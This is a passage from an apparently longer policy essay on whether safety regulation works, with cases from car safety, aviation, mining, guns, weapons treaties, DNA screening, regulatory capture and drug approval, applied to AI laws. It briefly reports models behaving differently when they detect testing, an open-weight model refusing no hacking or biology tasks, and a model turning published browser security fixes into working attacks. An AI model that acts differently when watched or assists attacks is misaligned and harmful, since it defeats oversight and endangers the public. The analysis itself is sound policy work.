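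Road deaths equal the number of crashes multiplied by the average deaths per crash. If new safety features cut deaths per crash by 20% but drivers crashed 25% more often, total deaths would stay the same, since 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. Pedestrians would be worse off, because a padded dashboard doesn't protect them and the extra crashes would hit more of them.

Peltzman studied the car safety features that the government made compulsory in the 1960s, including seat belts, padded instrument panels and energy-absorbing steering columns. According to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*, he found that they had not reduced total deaths, because additional deaths among pedestrians and other people outside the car offset the lives saved inside it. Peltzman was more cautious in a monograph published the same year, *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), where he described the evidence as broadly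 consistent with some increase in risk-taking.

Most later tests went against the stronger claim. *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (Robertson, 1977) contrasted that claim with several studies that found large reductions in deaths from seat belts and safer designs. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found that drivers took somewhat more risk, but that better engineering far outweighed this. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) applied Peltzman's model to richer data and found little or no extra risk-taking.

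Mandatory seat belt laws gave researchers a better test because states passed them in different years. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities*, used data from 1983 to 1997 and found that these laws reduced deaths among people in cars by 4% to 6%. That is far below 45%, partly because many people already wore belts and some ignored the law. Cohen and Einav also concluded that belts save fewer lives than NHTSA believed. They found no significant increase in deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, which would be expected if belted drivers had become more reckless.

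Anderson and colleagues (2023) reproduced the result in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* and added 22 years of data. FORRT, a database of replication studies, gives their updated estimate as 5% to 9% fewer deaths in cars under the stricter laws, which let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt.

*Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* covers Formula One from 1963 to 1973, when cars became safer but drivers became more reckless, so the number of casualties stayed about the same. Racing drivers' careers depend on speed, so they have a stronger incentive to take risks than commuters, who save only a few minutes by speeding. Riskier behavior is therefore more likely to offset safety improvements where people are competing to be first.

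### Why flying became so safe

Airlines have improved more than mines or cars. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, and a colleague estimated that a passenger's risk of dying on a commercial flight worldwide fell from about 1 in 350,000 between 1968 and 1977 to 1 in 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022, about 39 times lower.

Technology, regulation and commercial interest have all contributed to making dangerous industries safer, and their effects are hard to separate. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The engineer Don Bateman had already invented a device that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground, and some airlines had bought it. The Federal Aviation Administration then required the device on all large American airliners, including those of airlines that had not bought it, and crashes of this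 kind became much rarer.

Airlines also have strong reasons to avoid crashes, which destroy expensive aircraft and frighten customers. In 1978 Congress stopped controlling fares and routes but kept the safety rules. Critics expected airlines to spend less on maintenance, yet the accident rate kept falling. This counts against the idea that airlines were safe only because the government protected their profits, though it doesn't show how they would have behaved without safety rules. The economist Nancy Rose found in 1990 that less profitable airlines tended to have more accidents, especially among smaller airlines, so money did make some difference.

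Airlines around the world fly many of the same Boeing and Airbus models, but in Barnett's figures the risk is more than 30 times as high in the most dangerous group of countries as in the safest. Such comparisons are some of the best evidence that aircraft technology alone doesn't explain air safety. Strict regulators may account for part of the gap, though the safest countries also tend to have richer airlines and better airports.

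The American record again shows that years without a major airline crash prove little about safety. From February 2009 to January 2025, no American passenger airline had a major fatal crash. Then an airliner collided with an Army helicopter near Washington, and 67 people died. Investigators found that planes and helicopters had come close to each other near that airport more than 15,000 times in about three years, and that officials had not acted on the government's own data about the danger.

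### What the successes share, and how AI compares

People can measure the hazards in mines, cars and airliners. An inspector can test the air in a mine for methane or dust, and NHTSA can drive a car into a wall. Measurement also shows when safety gains are being lost. The 1969 Act limited coal dust, which causes black lung, and set up X-ray screening for the disease. According to *A Scourge Returns*, black lung affected about a third of miners who had worked underground for more than 25 years in the early 1970s, and by the 1990s it had almost disappeared. In the early 2000s, a doctor who read the X-rays noticed that severe cases seemed to be increasing again.

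AI developers can measure some dangerous abilities, such as how often an agent breaks into a practice network. Nobody can measure how likely a model is to cause a disaster once people are using it, and some models behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. A regulator could set a coal dust limit in milligrams, but a model's tendency to deceive has no comparable unit.

Regulators can now learn from frequent small AI failures, at least for loss of control. OpenAI's 19 published cases, the attack on Hugging Face and the Medicare breach are the kind of events a mine regulator would want to count. But there is no steady run of small biological attacks from which officials could learn whether a safeguard works.

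Preventing small failures may not prevent large ones, though, which was also a problem for Weil's plan to charge for near misses. Gowrisankaran and colleagues found that after a miner died at a coal mine, inspections there increased by 23% and less-serious accidents fell by 14%, but severe accidents did not change significantly. Severe accidents are rare, so the study may have missed an effect.

Mine inspectors can see most of what they need to, and they have time to look. MSHA's *At A Glance* records an average of 224 inspection hours per coal mine in fiscal year 2025. An AI inspector with that much time could check whether a test network is sealed off, who has access to a model's weights, and whether a company ran the tests it promised. These checks would be worth making and are the closest AI equivalent to checking a mine's roof supports, but they would not reveal what a model will do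 in untested situations. New York's new AI office is also far from having inspectors.

Safety regulation has worked best when the remedy already existed. Engineers knew how to ventilate mines long before the 1969 coal mine safety law, and seat belts existed before the government required them. The laws made everyone use them. AI has some such remedies, such as running dangerous tests on computers without internet access and protecting model weights from theft, and a law requiring every developer to adopt them could plausibly work as the coal law did. But nobody has yet invented a reliable way to control a much more capable system. AI also changes, unlike the methane in coal mines, so a safeguard that works on this year's model may fail on the next.

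AI developers may also respond to safety improvements more like racing drivers than like commuters, by taking more risks. A company with better monitoring might use it to give its agents more freedom or to release a stronger model sooner. Researchers could test for this in cars by counting pedestrian deaths, but an AI regulator would have to track how much riskier developers' plans become as their safeguards improve.

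## Can law stop people who mean to do harm?

Safety rules mostly push mine owners and airlines to prevent disasters that they already want to avoid. Laws against misuse are aimed partly at people who want to cause a disaster, such as terrorists. A common objection to these laws is that criminals and hostile states will ignore them, so only harmless people bear the burden.

### Deterring the criminal or controlling the supplier

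The objection is strongest against laws that threaten the wrongdoer with punishment. The threat works only on people who expect to be caught and who care about being punished. The September 11 hijackers planned to die. A hacker abroad may expect never to stand trial in the United States, and a government's own agents can count on its protection.

But a law can also bind the people who supply what a wrongdoer needs. A chemical dealer has a licence, a business and a fixed address, so the threat of a fine or closure gives the dealer a reason to obey. If the dealer refuses to sell to a terrorist, it doesn't matter that the terrorist would have ignored the law.

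Supplier controls work best when there are few suppliers and no good substitute for what they sell, and badly when large amounts are already in private hands or buyers can make the product at home. A government building a weapon can often supply itself, so these controls are mainly useful against individuals and small groups, though they also inconvenience every honest customer.

### Australia's gun law of 1996

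In April 1996 a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in Tasmania with two semi-automatic rifles that were legal at the time. Australia's governments responded within two weeks with the National Firearms Agreement. They banned civilians from owning semi-automatic rifles and pump-action shotguns, required owners to register every gun and lock it up, and stopped accepting self-defence as a reason to have one. The federal government bought back about 650,000 guns and destroyed them.

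Australia had 13 shootings that killed five or more victims in the 18 years up to and including Port Arthur, and none in the next 22 years, according to the University of Sydney's *Gun laws stopped mass shootings in Australia* (2018). The public health researcher Simon Chapman and colleagues calculated that if the rate had not changed, the odds against such a long gap were 200,000 to one.

The researcher Samara McPhedran objected that the years just before the law may have been the unusual ones. Eleven of the 13 shootings happened within one decade, and only two in the other eight years. Her objection is easier to test now that the quiet period after the law has ended. A man killed six members of his family at Osmington, Western Australia, in May 2018, and the attack at Bondi Beach in Sydney killed 15 people in December 2025. If the normal rate was one shooting every four years, as in those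 eight years, Australia should have had about seven between Port Arthur and Bondi, and the chance of two or fewer was about 2%. But two shootings are too few to estimate a normal rate reliably. If it was really one every eight years, the chance rises to nearly 30%. The fall was probably not just luck, but the odds against luck are much shorter than 200,000 to one.

The count also depends on the definition. Chapman (2026) says in *Decent law abiding shooters pose no public risk oh wait* that Osmington and Bondi were the only shootings since 1996 with four or more victims. That is true only for five or more victims, because shootings at Lockhart in 2014 and in Darwin in 2019 each killed four people.

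It is less clear that the ban on rapid-fire guns caused the fall. *A critical Response to “How firearm legislation impacts firearm mortality”* argues that the killers in six of the 13 early shootings could have used any type of gun, and that those in five of the other seven used a type that stayed legal. If so, the ban could have made a difference in only two cases. It also notes that Britain, which banned semi-automatic rifles in the 1980s, had five mass shootings in the 37 years before its ban and four in the 36 years after. In Canada, most gun laws had no measurable effect on mass killings, according to *Mass homicide by firearm in Canada*. The American criminologist Gary Kleck has argued that mass shooters could do as much harm with legal single-shot guns, but *Australia’s 1996 Gun Law Reforms Halted Mass Shootings for 22 Years* disputes this.

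This is a good argument against giving the ban all the credit, but a weaker one against crediting the whole agreement, which also made it harder to get and keep the guns that stayed legal.

Ordinary gun deaths are more frequent than massacres, so the law's effect on them should be easier to detect, but they were already falling before 1996. To account for this, Duenow and Connelly (2023), in *The effect of gun buy‐back law reform on homicides and suicides in Australia*, compared Australia with a weighted mix of countries, about 82% Spain and 18% Chile, whose combined gun homicide rate had closely followed Australia's before 1996. After the law, Australia had 0.135 fewer gun homicides per 100,000 people than this mix, or about 35 fewer deaths a year at its recent population. Using a different mix of countries for suicide, they estimated 77 fewer gun suicides a year.

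Leaving Spain out changed the homicide result very little. But the rate in the comparison mix rose slightly after 1996, so part of the gap may reflect what happened in other countries. There was also some evidence that people switched to other methods of killing, which would cancel part of the benefit.

Earlier studies disagree. Baker and McPhedran's *Gun Laws and Sudden Death* (2007) found a significant effect only on gun suicides. *The Australian firearms buyback and its effect on gun deaths* looked for sudden breaks in the trends and found no large effect on gun homicides or gun suicides. Some of these researchers had taken sides in the political debate. Chapman had campaigned for gun control, while Baker and McPhedran had declared ties to shooters' groups. *The Effects of the 1996 National Firearms Agreement in Australia*, a review by Ramchand and Saunders for the research organisation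 RAND, concludes that the strongest evidence is consistent with fewer gun suicides, mass shootings and killings of women.

The suicide results matter here even though suicide is not an attack on anyone else. The threat of prison cannot deter a suicidal person, so if the law prevented suicides, it must have done so by making guns harder to reach.

### What Bondi showed about the law's limits

At Bondi, a father and son allegedly opened fire on a Jewish holiday celebration. Authorities say the Islamic State group inspired them. AP's *Inquiry into antisemitic attack that left 15 dead in Sydney* (2026) reports that the father was licensed and legally owned six registered guns, which he shared with his unlicensed son. Police killed the father during the attack, and the son is in prison on charges of terrorism and murder.

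The registration system therefore worked as intended on paper, and both men still got guns through it. Chapman lists ten mass shootings in Australia and New Zealand, including Bondi, whose perpetrators had no history of violence or documented mental illness. Checking buyers' records would not have identified them. Limiting which guns anyone may own doesn't require officials to guess who is dangerous, but attackers can still use the guns that remain legal.

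Australia has 4.1 million guns, more than at the time of the Port Arthur massacre, according to the Department of Home Affairs' *Record number of firearms in Australia show need for gun reform laws* (2026). It has about 930,000 gun licences, which works out to more than four guns per licence.

New South Wales, where the attack happened, has since limited most owners to four guns and planned to start buying back the rest on 2 November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Australia’s New South Wales to start gun buyback spurred by Bondi attack* (2026). Four guns would still have been enough to arm both attackers. The official inquiry, the Royal Commission on Antisemitism and Social Cohesion (2026), urged governments to run a national buyback, but as of August that plan had stalled over who would pay. By November some legislators were trying to repeal the restrictions that followed the attack,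 according to The Queenslander's *‘Something has failed’* (2026).

### Two weapons treaties, one with inspectors

A government that builds a forbidden weapon is usually its own supplier. Other governments have to catch it building the weapon, which is hard without inspectors.

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans countries from developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspection system. The Soviet Union helped sponsor the treaty and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and the treaty gave outside inspectors no right to investigate. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme only in 1992. Countries spent years negotiating an inspection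 system, but in 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put companies' secrets at risk.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires members to declare their weapons and certain chemical factories. Inspectors watch the destruction of the weapons and visit the factories, including civilian ones, to check that nobody is diverting chemicals into weapons. By July 2023 they had verified the destruction of all declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes.

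They have been much less successful with weapons that members did not declare. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but the treaty body's investigators later found that its air force had used the nerve agent sarin in 2017. Also in 2017, Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile. In March 2018 somebody poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England with a type of nerve agent that Soviet scientists had developed. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, and Russia denied it. The treaty allows any member to demand a surprise inspection of another, but in its first quarter-century none did, partly because the accusation would be a serious diplomatic step.

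Inspection probably explains only some of the difference between the two treaties. The chemical treaty took effect after the Cold War, when the United States and Russia both wanted to get rid of ageing stockpiles. Thousands of tonnes of chemicals are also harder to hide than dangerous germs, which can fit in a small freezer. Inspectors might well have noticed a programme as large as the Soviet one, but they would have more trouble finding a single laboratory.

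### Explosives ingredients and made-to-order DNA

In the European Union, shops may not sell the public certain chemicals used in bombs above a set concentration unless the buyer has a licence. Since 2021, sellers and online marketplaces have also had to report suspicious purchases within 24 hours. Reporting can matter as much as the ban. In 2011, a chemical supplier and a freight company in the United States reported a suspicious order from a student in Texas to the authorities. The FBI found that he was planning a bombing, and a court sentenced him to life in prison.

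Farmers and businesses still need many of these materials, so a patient attacker can pose as a legitimate buyer. The Norwegian terrorist Anders Breivik set up a farming business before his 2011 attacks and used it as cover for buying fertiliser. Attackers can also switch materials, as the IRA did after Britain restricted some fertilisers in Northern Ireland in the 1970s. Nobody has a good estimate of how many bombings these rules prevent, because a would-be bomber who gives up when a shop refuses to sell usually leaves no record.

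DNA synthesis companies, which make genetic material to order for laboratories, could be a similar checkpoint for biological weapons. Many of them voluntarily check each order against a list of dangerous organisms and verify who the customer is. An industry group of companies that do this has said its members hold about 80% of the market. A careful attacker could look for a company outside the group and might avoid the checks altogether. This is a strong reason to make screening compulsory, because extending it to the remaining 20% of the market would do more to stop such an attacker than screening the first 80%.

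The checks also need testing. In an FBI-approved exercise, Kevin Esvelt and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered pieces of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 providers, and 36 filled the order. A rule requiring only some kind of screening might have changed little.

The law has been slow to require even screening. The American government has issued voluntary guidance since 2010, and in 2024 the White House told federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to replace that policy within 90 days, but they missed the deadline. At the start of 2026, no federal law required every American provider to screen its orders, though members of both parties had introduced bills that would. The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025 as part of a wider biotechnology law, but the proposal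 will not be binding until the European Parliament and the member states agree on it.

### AI developers as suppliers

The RAISE Act also regulates suppliers, in this case a few large AI developers, and doesn't depend on criminals obeying it. It relies on companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic to carry out the precautions they have promised, so that a criminal who asks their models for help with a weapon doesn't get it.

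These companies can keep more control over their product than a gun dealer, who loses control of a gun at the sale. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can refuse individual requests, watch for suspicious patterns and close accounts. The developer of an open-weight model gives up that control, because users can run the model on their own machines and remove its safeguards. Nor could a government recover every downloaded copy through a buyback like Australia's for guns. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes a test by the nonprofit SaferAI of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model refused none of the testers' tasks in offensive hacking or potentially dangerous biology.

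This weakens AI laws more the closer open-weight models are to the best closed ones. The research group Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months on its general index of ability. Two of the leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, come from Chinese companies, so criminals could still download capable models even if an American law stopped every American company from publishing its weights.

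The gap may be longer for the abilities that matter most to criminals. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the research group's findings, includes an October 2026 estimate of six to seven months in cybersecurity. But a few months earlier, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, put the cyber gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The gap also depends on the type of test. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on LessWrong, found a gap of eight to ten months on private tests but four to six on public ones, possibly because developers can train their models to do well on tests they have seen.

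Most of these estimates fall between four and seven months. They measure the time since the public release of a comparable closed model, so defenders may have longer if a developer gives them access before release.

### What a few months are worth

Suppose a new closed model can find weaknesses in widely used software that nobody could find before. Let *D* be the number of months defenders need to fix those weaknesses, and *L* the number of months before an open-weight model can find them too. If the closed model's safeguards fail at once, criminals have an advantage for *D* months. If the safeguards hold, the advantage lasts only

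$$\max(0,\; D - L)$$

months. With *D* at eight months and *L* at six, good safeguards cut the dangerous period from eight months to two. With *L* at four, they only halve it. If defenders need just three months, either gap is long enough to prevent the danger entirely.

The benefit is therefore large where defenders can move quickly, as they sometimes can in software. A company can use the closed model to find and fix flaws in its own code before criminals have an equally good tool. But the fixes must also reach users. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks. The developers had published the fixes but not yet shipped them to users, so anyone with the model could use the fixes to find the flaws. A hospital that takes a year to update its computers would gain little from six months' warning.

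The British institute warns that the shrinking gap leaves defenders less time to prepare for new kinds of attack, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. A law on developers can't stop this by itself, because the gap depends largely on companies the law may not reach. New York would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no assets or business in the United States. An agreement between the American and Chinese governments could cover more companies, but inspectors would have the same difficulty as with weapons. They might find a large data centre where a company trains a model, but a finished model is harder to find because it fits on a few hard drives.

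Delay helps much less against an engineered epidemic. If it takes five years to build the vaccine factories and air filters that would contain one, a six-month delay shortens the dangerous period by only a tenth. Compulsory screening of DNA orders would probably add more protection, because it would apply to every customer, no matter which AI model had helped them.

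## When does regulation fail or cost more than it saves?

Compulsory screening of DNA orders would cost every honest laboratory some money and slow its work, and it might still miss a dangerous customer. Most safety rules carry a similar risk. A law that looks sensible can do more harm than good if the regulator serves the industry, knows too little, works too slowly, or pushes people towards another danger.

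### How an industry can win over its regulator

The economist George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), argued that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit, often to keep out competitors. They can because the gains go to a few companies while the losses are spread across everybody. At the time, limits on oil imports cost Americans about $5 billion a year in higher prices. That was roughly $25 a person, too little to make most voters study oil policy, but the industry gained enough in total for oil companies to hire lobbyists. A cash subsidy of half the $5 billion would have been worth as much to the industry, but existing refiners would have had to share it with newcomers.

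Most of Stigler's evidence is about prices and competition, not safety. For example, the Civil Aeronautics Board controlled airline fares and routes until the 1978 reform, and when Stigler wrote, it had not let any new major airline start up since 1938.

One of Stigler's examples does look like a safety rule. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana limited a truck's load to 7,000 pounds if it served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the railway, but allowed 14,000 pounds if it served only one. A truck wears out the road equally in both cases, so the lower limit is hard to explain except as protection for the railways. But Stigler also found that states with better roads allowed heavier trucks, as one would expect if they wanted to protect the roads. Both the railways and the public seem to have had some influence.

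Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve its industry instead of the public. Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler's article never used the phrase. People now blame capture for almost any regulatory failure, and Carpenter and Moss (2014) call for better proof in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*. They think anyone alleging capture should say what the public interest was, show that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted, and show that the industry intended this and did enough to have plausibly caused it. Showing that the industry benefits from a rule isn't enough, because a rule can help an industry by accident or help the public too.

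The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* points out that, by Carpenter and Moss's own admission, probably no case meets this test without controversy, though the Civil Aeronautics Board comes closest. Such a strict test will miss some real capture, but Carpenter and Moss accept this because they think false diagnoses are the more common mistake.

Carpenter and Moss also argue that capture is a matter of degree. Suppose a good rule would prevent $500 million of harm a year at a cost of $200 million. If lobbying weakens it so that it prevents only $300 million, the public still gains $100 million a year, and repealing the rule would be a mistake. They call this weak capture. If the rule prevents only $100 million of harm at the same cost, the capture is strong, and the public would be better off with no rule or a completely new one.

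### The offshore drilling regulator before Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers, and about 4.9 million barrels of oil spilled into the sea. The Minerals Management Service (MMS), the federal agency that regulated safety on the rig, also leased the seabed to oil companies and collected the government's revenue from them. Government investigators had already reported that some MMS employees took gifts from oil companies and had sexual relationships with company employees. Carrigan (2014) writes in *Captured by Disaster?* that MMS seemed at first glance to be perhaps the clearest case of regulatory capture in recent history.

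The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, which reported in January 2011, traced the blowout to mistakes by BP, Halliburton and Transocean, but it also criticised the government. Under several presidents, the Minerals Management Service (MMS) had tried to make companies run their rigs according to a documented safety plan, a form of management-based regulation. The industry objected, and MMS adopted the rule only in September 2010, five months after the explosion. Industry objections also helped to stop a plan to make companies report more accidents, so the law did not require them to report near misses or uncontrolled releases of oil and gas, which might have warned of a worse accident.

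From 2004 to 2009, before the explosion, offshore workers died more than four times as often per hour worked in American waters as in European ones. According to the legal scholar Weaver, the National Commission thought different regulation was the most likely reason. Yet American companies reported fewer injuries than companies in comparable countries, so they were probably leaving many out.

The abandoned reporting plan comes close to meeting Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture. Better information about accidents would plausibly have served the public, and the government dropped the plan after the industry pressed it to. But MMS itself had proposed the plan. The Office of Management and Budget, part of the White House, blocked it because it agreed with the companies that the plan would cost them too much, so if this was capture, it happened above the level of the regulator.

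Carrigan's explanation fits this episode well. The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011) reports his view that most commentators gave too much weight to the conflict between MMS's safety and revenue work, and too little to the pressure from Congress, presidents and the public to produce more energy. The worst misconduct, he says, took place largely in the revenue unit, which worked separately from the staff who regulated the rigs. This defence is incomplete, because government investigators reported a month after the explosion that some inspectors in Louisiana had also accepted gifts, such as tickets to sports events.

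If Carrigan is right, reorganising the agency will help less than people hoped. The government split MMS so that one agency awards leases and another enforces safety rules (National Academies, *Modernizing the U.S. Offshore Oil and Gas Inspection Program*, 2021). This removes a conflict of interest, but politicians who want more oil can pressure the new safety agency too. The National Commission thought the split did not protect safety officials well enough, and recommended giving them an independent agency within the same department.

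### When Boeing checked its own aircraft

In October 2018 and March 2019, two almost new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty reading from one sensor caused flight control software called MCAS to push the plane's nose down repeatedly. Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* (2020) reports that congressional investigators found Boeing had concealed the software's existence from pilots and withheld crucial information from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

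The FAA had certified the 737 MAX in March 2017, but Boeing employees did much of the checking on the FAA's behalf. An FAA office of about 45 people oversaw the roughly 1,500 Boeing employees in this role. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists production pressures at Boeing among the main causes that the investigators identified.

The two official inquiries explain the FAA's part differently. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, blames regulatory capture. The committee's Republicans called it partisan. In *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* (2021), the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process, but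 that the process did not deal adequately with new technology in an old model. The inspector general also found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

A regulator's ignorance can look like capture from outside, since in both cases the regulator approves something dangerous that the company wants to sell. But they need different remedies. Replacing every official who was friendly with Boeing would not have helped their successors understand how MCAS worked.

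After the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, the FAA let the planes keep flying despite knowing the risk. Its analysts estimated in December 2018 that, without a fix, the fault could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. A second plane crashed three months later, while Boeing was still working on new software.

Defenders of delegation can point out that flying became far safer during the decades when the FAA relied on manufacturers' engineers. The FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told the Senate in 2019 that doing without those engineers would take roughly 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion. If that is a yearly cost, it comes to $18 billion over ten years. The 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, a loss of about $3.5 billion at the roughly $10 million per life that American regulators use, and cost Boeing around $20 billion. Preventing one such disaster in ten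 years would therefore roughly cover the cost of the extra staff, but only if they found a fault that Boeing's own engineers had missed or played down.

In 2020 Congress chose a cheaper reform, which kept delegation but gave the FAA the power to approve the individual Boeing employees who work on its behalf. The FAA also accepted all 14 recommendations in the audit, though the inspector general doubted whether the agency's oversight could spot the next serious danger at Boeing. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight because workers had not put back the bolts that held it. Nobody died, and the fault was in manufacturing rather than design, but the accident suggests the doubt was reasonable.

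### Drugs that arrive late

Around 1960, a sedative called thalidomide caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children, mostly in Europe. Few of them were American, because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had refused to approve the drug without better evidence that it was safe. In 1962 Congress passed a stricter law that required companies to prove a new drug was effective, not only safe, and to wait for FDA approval before selling it. Previously, they could start selling a drug if the agency did not object in time. So a 1938 law had already kept thalidomide off the American market, and the 1962 law mainly dealt with a different problem.

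In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman estimated what the new law had cost. Companies had introduced about 41 new drugs a year from 1951 to 1962, but only about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. He saw little sign that the law had mainly kept out useless drugs. He concluded that it had hurt patients as much as a 5% to 10% tax on their medicines would have.

He probably blamed too much of the decline on the law, because the number of new drugs had started falling before 1962 and also fell abroad. In 1978 Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the United States with Britain, which had not passed such a law in 1962. Over the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. If the British figures show what would have happened anyway, stricter American regulation still roughly doubled the cost of discovering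 a drug.

The pharmacologist William Wardell found in the early 1970s that many drugs reached patients in Britain years before patients in the United States, a delay that became known as the drug lag. If a drug would save 2,000 lives a year, a two-year delay means 4,000 deaths that it could have prevented. Officials have little reason to worry about those deaths because nobody can tell which patients the drug would have saved, but the public will blame them if they approve a drug as harmful as thalidomide.

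Deaths from regulatory delay are hard to count fairly. Critics often cite beta blockers, heart drugs that European doctors used long before the FDA approved one, timolol, for heart attack survivors in November 1981. These drugs could save thousands of American lives a year. But the large Norwegian trial showing that timolol reduced deaths among survivors came out only in April of that year. Another beta blocker, practolol, which the FDA had not approved, damaged patients' eyes and abdomens, and its British maker withdrew it from general use in the 1970s.

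The 1962 law also had a benefit that is easier to count. It required the FDA to find out whether the drugs already on sale worked. By 1984 the agency had reviewed nearly all of 3,443 products and found that 1,051, about 31%, were not effective. Some of these products had been selling for decades. This weakens Peltzman's argument, which relied on doctors and patients learning from experience which drugs were worth buying.

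Part of the delay came from a shortage of reviewers rather than from the law's standard of proof. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees and hire more staff, and the typical review time fell from about two years to about one. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster reviews had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that any additional harm from unsafe drugs had taken away at most 56,000. Critics worry that an agency that depends on companies' fees will go easy on them, but by these estimates patients gained overall even if it did.

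### Nuclear power and the dangers of doing without it

American nuclear plants became much more expensive to build in the 1970s and 1980s, while safety rules for them multiplied. In a 2020 study of five decades of construction costs, Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues attributed about 30% of the increase between 1976 and 1987 to safety requirements. More than half of the increase came from indirect costs such as supervising workers. The two shares can overlap, because a rule that changes halfway through construction gives supervisors and engineers more to do. But regulation can't explain all of the high costs. In some recent plants, workers got as little as one-thirteenth as much done per hour as the industry had expected.

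South Korea also regulates reactor safety, yet its construction costs fell over several decades as it kept building similar reactors. Some critics distrust the Korean industry's figures. If the figures are roughly right, much of the increase in American costs came from changing rules, varied designs and badly run construction sites rather than from having safety rules at all.

Making nuclear power scarce or expensive can also cause deaths, depending on what replaces it. After the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011, Japan shut down all its other reactors and burned more imported fuel. Electricity prices rose by as much as 38% in some regions, and people used less heating. Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated in 2019 that this caused at least 1,280 additional deaths from cold in 21 cities between 2011 and 2014. Those cities hold 28% of Japan's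 population, so if the rest of the country responded similarly, the total was about 4,600. Japan's government has attributed one death to radiation from the accident and more than 2,000 to the evacuation and its aftermath.

The estimate is uncertain because the government was also urging people to save electricity, which may have led some to turn down their heating. It also leaves out any accident the shutdown prevented. A parliamentary inquiry blamed the disaster partly on collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, so people had good reason to doubt that the other reactors were safe. But counting deaths alone, the shutdown would have had to prevent about two more accidents like Fukushima in four years to be worth it. Japan could have inspected the plants one at a time and restarted the safest ones sooner. That would have been easier with a regulator people trusted,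 so weak regulation before the accident probably made the overreaction worse.

### Why fixed costs favour large firms

Much of the cost of obeying a law is the same for any firm. A company of 50 people needs to understand the same rules as a company of 50,000, and a safety test may cost as much for a product with few customers as for a popular one. If the fixed cost of compliance is *F* and a firm's revenue is *R*, the law costs it *F/R* per dollar of revenue. With *F* at $3 million a year:

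| Firm's yearly revenue | Cost per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|
| $10 million | 30 cents |
| $100 million | 3 cents |
| $500 million | 0.6 cents |
| $20 billion | 0.015 cents |

If the smallest firm normally keeps 10 cents of each dollar as profit, the law turns that profit into a loss of 20 cents, but it barely changes the largest firm's profit. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two real examples of regulation burdening smaller firms more. Established drug companies can afford the FDA's requirements far more easily than small innovators can, and the costs of the 2010 Dodd-Frank banking law led many smaller banks to leave the business.

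Large firms may therefore support a rule that hurts them a little if it hurts their rivals much more. The economist Kip Viscusi suspected this in the textile industry, where large firms stopped asking for changes to a rule on cotton dust once they had paid to comply with it. Carpenter and Moss reply that a law can also survive because the public likes it or because Congress finds any law hard to change. Politics also doesn't always favour the largest firms. Stigler found that under the oil import limits, the smallest refiners could import 11.4% of the oil they used and the largest only 3.8%.

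Exempting small firms from a law spares them its cost, but is only safe if those firms are not especially dangerous. The 1952 mine safety law's exemption for small mines did not meet this condition, because small mines can explode too. An exemption can also discourage firms from growing past the threshold. A company would not give up much growth to save 0.6 cents on the dollar, but it might to save 10 cents.

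### What better design can prevent

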